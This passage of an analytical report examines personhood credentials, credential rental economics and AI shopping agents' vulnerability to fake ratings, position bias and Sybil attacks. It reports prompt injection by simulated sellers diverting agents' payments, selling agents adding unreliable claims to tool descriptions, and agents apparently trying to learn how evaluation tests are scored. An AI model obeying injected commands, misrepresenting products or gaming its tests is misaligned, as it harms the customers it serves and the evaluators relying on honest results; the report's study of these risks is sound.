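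A project called PACT would have browsers prove that a user has something fairly scarce, such as an existing account, a subscription or a phone number. This would exclude fewer people, but attackers can buy these things as cheaply as anyone else. A Russian phone verification costs 8 cents, so requiring one would do little to stop them.

### What happens when people rent out their credentials

Idena's problem could affect any of these systems, because a real person can always let someone else use their credential. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service lets people use one credential without limit. Limiting the number of accounts per credential makes each credential less useful to a bot operator, but not worthless.

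Suppose renting a credential costs $5 a month. The table shows the operator's monthly profit on each credential, before other costs.

| Monthly earnings per bot account | One account on one website | One account on each of two websites | Three accounts on one website |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | –$2 | $1 | $4 |
| $97 | $92 | $189 | $286 |

If each credential allows only one account on one website, a rent of $5 a month would stop bots that earn $3 a month but not those that earn $97. Smith expected each of his 1,040 bots to earn about $97 a month in 2017. Renting credentials for all of them would have cost him $5,200 a month, about 5% of the royalties he expected.

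The second website makes even the $3 bots profitable, because the operator pays the rent only once. Neither website can detect this, because the feature that keeps Nadia's accounts separate also keeps the operator's separate. Judging whether a credential requirement will deter bots therefore means considering how much an operator could earn by using the same credential elsewhere.

Even if people rent out their credentials, requiring them limits the number of accounts an operator can run better than most existing checks do. Renting one for five dollars a month costs far more than a British phone verification, which costs 10 cents. Smith could invent family members, but a credential requirement would have forced him to find 1,040 real people, any of whom could have reported him. But if 1% of people in a country of 10 million rented out their credentials, operators could run 100,000 accounts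 on each website.

Credentials are more effective when a website also catches bots, because each ban uses up a real person. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include getting past identity checks, at a median price of $25. If recruiting each person costs $25 on top of the $5 rent, an account that lasts *L* months has to earn more than

$5 + $25/*L*

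a month. That comes to $30 if the website bans it after one month, but only about $7 if it lasts a year. Detection and credentials therefore work better together than either does alone.

Issuers could also make renting out credentials riskier. In one design that Porcelli describes, the buyer of a token could steal the seller's secret. People might hesitate to sell a token for $5 if they could lose their whole credential. But this design has not yet been adapted to the tokens Porcelli proposes, and it would be less of a deterrent to people who care little about their credentials or are desperate for money. Requiring a new face scan at every login would make long rentals harder, but it would annoy honest users and create more biometric data to protect.

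Stealing a credential is even cheaper for an operator who can infect phones. The victim might find out only when a website refused her an account because someone had already used her code. She would then have to prove that the credential was hers, which is awkward in a system designed to hide who owns it. Regular checks by the issuer would limit how long a thief could use the credential.

Even if nobody rents or steals credentials, a credential doesn't show how its holder behaves. The people who sold five-star reviews to Amazon merchants were real and could have obtained credentials. A real survey participant can have a language model write the answers, and Westwood cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used AI for open-ended questions. A credential would stop one person from taking the same survey a thousand times, but the researcher would still need to check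 the answers. Credentials are much better suited to enforcing per-person limits, such as STOC's maximum of five papers per author, than rules about quality or honesty.

### Privacy, coercion and the power of issuers

Digital rights groups warn in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) that the EU wallet, though meant to hide people's identities, could make Europeans easier to track. Even with perfect cryptography, an issuer that works with a website can guess who someone is by comparing when tokens were collected with when accounts were opened. If Nadia collects new tokens at 9:14 and somebody opens an account at 9:15, that person is probably Nadia. Porcelli proposes having browsers collect tokens well in advance.

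Adler and colleagues reply more broadly that, without such credentials, websites under attack may demand passports and selfies. This is persuasive where a credential replaces such a demand, but much less so where people could previously join without proving anything. A cheap, convenient credential may also encourage websites to ask for proof more often.

Many people also have good reasons to keep two accounts on one website. A teacher might use one under her own name and another to discuss her illness. A website could allow three accounts per credential, but the $3 bots would then become profitable again, as the last column of the table shows. Adler and colleagues leave open whether people should have a right to several verified accounts.

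Coercion is harder to defend against, because the site code can become evidence. Police who force Nadia to unlock her phone could calculate her code for a dissident forum and look for it in the forum's records. The forum could reduce the danger by changing everybody's code each month and deleting the old ones, but then anyone it had banned could return the next month. An abusive partner or employer could also take over a credential, and the website would detect nothing unusual.

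Without reading anybody's posts, a government could also refuse credentials to its critics, which would make their unverified statements easier to dismiss as the work of bots. Porcelli acknowledges that a state could cut someone off by revoking the identity behind the tokens. Any tokens that person already held would work only until they expired.

Issuers can also abuse their position for profit. A dishonest issuer could create a million credentials for people who don't exist, and websites would struggle to notice because the credentials reveal nothing about their holders. World raises a particular concern because Sam Altman runs OpenAI and also co-founded the company that led World's development. This gives him an interest both in AI that can pass for a person and in a product that tells people from AI.

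Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open software and several competing issuers. Publishing the number of credentials would help auditors catch an issuer that has more holders than there are eligible residents, though they might miss a smaller fraud. Competition lets people use another issuer if one rejects them or loses their trust. But it also lets each person hold more credentials, so a website that accepts five issuers to avoid depending on one may have to allow five accounts per person.

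## What changes when AI agents are the audience, the buyers and the sellers?

A personhood credential can show that an account belongs to a real person, but that person may be using software to operate it. AI agents, which can post, buy and take other actions with little step-by-step direction, now visit websites on behalf of millions of people. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that can be held responsible for what it does.

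On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). A quarter of them use it daily, mostly for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Amazon also has an agent that can buy tens of millions of products from other companies' shops (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026, *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*).

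Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its AI agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale. The fee gives Meta a reason to steer Muse towards businesses that pay, so an agent may not serve only the person it acts for.

### Moltbook and the inflated skill

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, was supposed to be for AI agents only, with people watching. Within days it claimed about 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz then found the site's database open and counted only about 17,000 human owners in it, or one for every 88 agents. Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, which would be a third of the claimed total if it included all of them.

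Wiz also found that Moltbook had no way of checking whether an "agent" was an AI, so people could pose as agents. Some posts had attracted attention because agents seemed to be discussing their own existence or plotting against their owners. Readers couldn't tell whether an agent had written such a post unprompted, its owner had told it what to write, or a person had typed it. Meta bought the site in March 2026.

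Early that year, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested the registry now called ClawHub, where people download "skills" for the agent program OpenClaw. A skill is a package of instructions and code that helps an agent do a task. O'Reilly uploaded a harmless one and inflated its download count to more than 4,000, which made it the most downloaded skill in the registry. Developers in several countries installed it. A criminal could have used the same method to run malicious code on their computers, much as people have used fake stars on GitHub to promote malware.

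False claims of popularity can also mislead an agent directly. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested models that recommend one option from a list. Claims such as "12k+ GitHub stars" lowered their accuracy by 8% to 25.5%, and claims about units sold lowered it by 18.5% to 24.5%.

### How agents choose what to buy

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to search for businesses, ask them questions, compare their offers and pay. The customer's benefit from a purchase was

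*V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price, *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *V* is twice the average price of the items. If the items usually cost $20, a complete order for $18 was worth $22 to the customer, while an $18 order from a restaurant without the outdoor seating was a loss of $18.

When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. With an ordinary search, going from three results to 100 lowered customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 could probably have done better, because it ran with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not lead to better purchases.

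The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60–100% of the time and often never accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, though the smallest gap they report, for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, was 60% against 13.3%, or about 4.5-fold. This preference harms the customer only when a later offer would have been better.

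Accepting the first offer also rewards Sybil attacks, in which one seller registers under many names. If ten sellers reply to each request in random order, each wins 10% of the sales. If one of them registers 90 extra names, it makes 91 of the 100 offers and wins 91% of the sales, without faking reviews or cutting prices.

Some businesses in the simulation advertised fake awards, invented satisfied customers or made alarming claims about their rivals. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands to the agent in ordinary text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the manipulative business.

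Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied the final choice more closely. They showed agents a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight types of product, they created 500 versions of the page with random changes to positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They then estimated a score *U* for each product, which adds up the weight a model gives to each feature, so that the chance of buying product *j* is

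e^(*U*ⱼ) ÷ Σₖ e^(*U*ₖ).

The table below shows how each change affects the chance that an agent buys a product it would otherwise buy 10% of the time. The last row follows from the published weights.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Shop adds an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Shop adds a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
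| Product moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |

The first row suggests that fake reviews could be worth more when agents shop. In the earlier Amazon example, five fake reviews raised a product's rating only from 4.4 to 4.46 stars. A site that rounds to one decimal place would show 4.5, and that extra tenth of a star would double the chance that GPT-4.1 picks the product.

Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a page. The preferred positions differed between models and could change without warning. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so sellers could suddenly lose customers without changing anything.

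In a further test, a second model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three quarters of the changes were not statistically significant, but a phone case gained 23.6 points when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer. Only one seller at a time rewrote a description, so the test didn't measure what happens when every seller does it.

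### What newer models do better

Experiments from 2026 use different tasks, so they can't show exactly how much agents have improved. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels, showing each set of options in two orders. Five small models picked the first hotel 88–100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to differences between the hotels, and more capable models did so more consistently.

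Two other studies still found large position effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a strong bias towards the first option. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose software tools. When the listings were identical, being listed first raised a tool's share by about 72 percentage points, although Claude favoured the second position. These results are compatible with Kireyev's, because a model that always breaks ties by position may still pick the better hotel when the hotels differ.

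An AI agent can choose consistently and still be an easy target for fake ratings. Kireyev finds that at around $250 a night, GPT-5.4 valued an extra point on a ten-point review scale at $107, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano valued it at $500. Faking a tenth of a point would be worth about $11 a night with the first model and $50 with the second. Kireyev also finds that the models that responded to the hotels valued quality more highly than studies suggest human travellers do, which gives hotels an extra reason to buy reviews.

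### Can an agent that reads everything ignore a flood?

There is a strong argument that floods of offers will matter less when agents do the buying. Unlike a person, an agent could read every offer, so an honest seller's would no longer get lost among thousands of others. If reading an offer costs a hundredth of a cent, reading 10,000 costs $1, which is reasonable for a $200 purchase.

In Anderson and de Palma's model of junk mail, messages crowd each other out, which eventually discourages senders. An AI agent that reads every message removes that crowding, so flooding it with offers stops being profitable only if the agent can also recognise a bad one.

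In Microsoft's simulated market, more results led agents to make worse purchases, which counts against the argument. But the simulation used 2025 models, most of which never contacted all the businesses they found. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test with newer models, because its buying agents received every description in a list of only ten.

The experiment used ten real software tools advertised as collecting data from Amazon and ten advertised as collecting it from Instagram. Running every tool on 30 products or accounts beforehand established which of 360 questions each could answer. On Amazon, choosing tools at random would answer 28% of the questions, and choosing the right tool every time would answer 98%. Each tool had a selling agent with accurate information about what the tool returned. The agent's only instruction was to get its tool chosen more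 often, and it could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The buying agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, had only the descriptions to go on.

All five selling models added claims about data that their tools usually failed to return, but to very different degrees. These are the results for Amazon:

| Measure | Vendors' original descriptions | Rewritten by four of the models | Rewritten by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
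|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable claims per description | 0.4 | 0.9–1.6 | 5.6 |
| Choices won by the most capable tool | About 63% | 21–70% | 11% |
| Questions answered | 87–89% | At most 7 points lower | 29–31% |

With four of the models, the buyers could still recognise useful tools. In 11 of those 16 markets, they answered more questions at the end than at the start, because longer lists of features helped them choose. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the tools all looked alike, and the buyers then took the first tool on the list 61–79% of the time. A database of seller contacts won customers because it was described as a product tool, though it could answer none of the questions.

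The buying agents therefore failed even though they had only ten offers to read. Reading every offer helps when the offers contain reliable information, as they mostly did under the other four models, but it can't recover information lost when all the sellers make the same claims. Tang and colleagues deliberately hid the vendors' names and usage figures, which real buyers could use, but O'Reilly showed that usage figures are easy to inflate too.

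The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when they were asked to claim only what their tools returned. A marketplace can't rely on this, since each vendor writes its own agent's instructions. Warning the buyers isn't reliable either, because in *Advertising to Agents* a warning changed the behaviour of only one of five models. That study recommends that registries list capabilities in standard fields, keep sales text away from the agent and randomise the order. Random order stops a seller from buying the top position, but the lists in *Toolflation* were already in random order and the buyers still did little better than chance.

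Tang and colleagues make the more promising suggestion that the marketplace publish records of what each tool actually returns. A seller can easily copy a rival's description, but would have to build a better tool to match its results. The marketplace would have to vary its tests and keep them secret, because selling agents might try to learn how the tests are scored. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in August 2026 that agents had tried to do this in an evaluation.

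Shopping might not become cheaper even if AI agents judged every product perfectly. In Guo and colleagues' model, shoppers comparing two products give too much weight to whichever difference stands out, price or quality. If an assistant correctly lists the best two but leaves the choice to the shopper, some people buy the worse one. An agent that chooses for them avoids this mistake, but the better product's seller can sometimes charge more because the agent never undervalues quality.

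### When a bot is a customer

The advertising industry has generally treated a declared bot's ad views as invalid traffic. That rule makes little sense if the bot is a Muse agent about to spend $200 of its user's money. Advertisers would lose real customers if they filtered out every bot, but if they accepted every visitor that claims to be a shopping agent, fraudsters could easily pass off their bots as buyers. They therefore need to know whom an agent serves and whether it has permission to buy.

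An ad's value depends on which model the shopper uses. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, the "Sponsored" label made a product slightly less attractive, but an ad can also move the product to the top row. With both effects combined, a product that had a 10% chance of being chosen in the bottom row would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An advertiser who pays the same price for all three could be wasting money on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

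Advertisers largely avoid this problem if they pay for completed sales, which is how Meta plans to charge businesses for Muse. They don't have to decide whether a view came from a human, though somebody could still claim credit for a sale that would have happened anyway. Earnings checks such as ViceROI could also keep working if ad networks learn what honest income from agents looks like.

The ad industry has begun to write standards for AI agents, but they mostly cover agents that trade ad space rather than agents that see the ads. In November 2025, for example, the IAB Tech Lab published a draft framework for running software agents inside ad auctions.

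### Why limits have to follow the principal

A principal can copy an agent almost for free. If a shop allows two concert tickets per agent, somebody with 500 copies can buy 1,000 tickets. A limit for each company that supplies agents would be too strict, because millions of OpenAI customers would have to share one allowance. The shop needs a limit for each principal, so it has to know which agents share a principal.

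Reputation has the same problem. A seller whose agent cheats customers can retire it and register another. This is known as whitewashing, and agents make it even easier. Buying agents may already penalise newcomers enough to discourage it. The weights published by Allouah and colleagues imply that a product with ten reviews would have to cost between about an eighth and a third as much as an otherwise identical one with 1,000 reviews to be equally attractive. They tested only much smaller changes, but this extrapolation suggests that a good record could be very valuable. It also suggests that honest newcomers could lose a lot, and that cheats could gain a lot by buying fake reviews.

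A refundable deposit would make abandoning an identity costly without requiring the principal's name. The deposit would have to be larger than the profit from cheating, and the right amount is hard to set if the same agent can sell both a $5 phone case and a $5,000 holiday.

### Systems already in use

Web Bot Auth lets a website check which company's agent is visiting. The agent signs each request with the company's private key, much as software signs files under C2PA. The signature covers the website's address and an expiry time, so an impostor can't reuse it on another site or after it expires. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, began supporting the method in 2025, and OpenAI uses it for its ChatGPT agent.

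The signature is much stronger evidence than a bot's description of itself, which anyone can copy. But it identifies OpenAI, not the customer, so the concert shop still couldn't tell whether 500 visits came from 500 fans or one ticket dealer. The shop also learns little from an unsigned visit, which may come from a person, an honest agent without a key or a fraudster.

Payment systems can provide more information about whoever an agent is acting for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in 2025 with more than 60 organisations, uses signed "mandates" that record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. A shop can use a mandate to settle a dispute over whether the customer approved a purchase. Mandates do less to enforce purchase limits, such as two tickets per person, because one person can have several cards.

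ERC-8004, which has run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, is meant to let agents carry a reputation between marketplaces. It has three public registries, one each for agents' identities, feedback from their customers, and checks of their work. Owners are not allowed to review their own agents, but they can get around this rule by opening a second wallet.

The specification warns that fake identities can inflate an agent's reputation. Software requesting an agent's average score must therefore name the reviewers whose feedback should count. This depends on choosing those reviewers well, just as rules that measure trust from a chosen starting point depend on choosing that point well. The warning is about the design and doesn't show how much of the feedback is fake.

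Reviewers can attach proof of payment, like a verified-purchase label, but this may be a weaker safeguard here than on Amazon. The Amazon seller in the earlier example lost $19 on each fake review, mostly on the product. An owner who buys a digital service from their own agent gets the money back and loses only the transaction fees.

### Systems still on paper

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that each running copy of an AI system could carry an identifier linked to information such as its developer and past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) also discusses tying an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held responsible. Customers misled by a selling agent could then complain about that person or company, even if the name the agent sold under no longer exists.

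*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to record a user's permission for an agent to act. The design extends the technology behind "log in with" buttons and uses three signed records. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third states what the user allows the agent to do. For example, Omar could authorise his agent to buy one pair of headphones for up to $80 before Friday. The shop could check the limit before accepting the order, and would know whom to contact if something went wrong.

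This could reveal far more about Omar than a cash purchase would. A personhood credential could replace his name with a code specific to that site, so that all his agents would share one allowance at the concert shop. Copying an agent 500 times would then no longer get round the limit, although renting 500 people's credentials still could.

According to Osmonbekov, Meta is also developing a Personal Agent Protocol, with partners including Shopify and Walmart, to define how customers' agents deal securely with businesses' agents. If the protocol becomes common, shops could receive structured requests instead of visits from software that imitates a person clicking through pages. Wide use would also give Meta more influence over which sellers people find.

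*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers how closely markets for agents should connect to the human economy. Closer connections make these markets more useful but make a crash or a wave of fraud harder to contain. The paper recommends designing the markets deliberately, with reliable identities and reputations, before they emerge by accident. For shopping, the choice of how closely to connect them is already narrowing, because Muse and Dots spend ordinary money in ordinary shops. A marketplace where agents trade only with one another could still start with strict rules about principals and relax them once there was evidence that its records were hard to fake.
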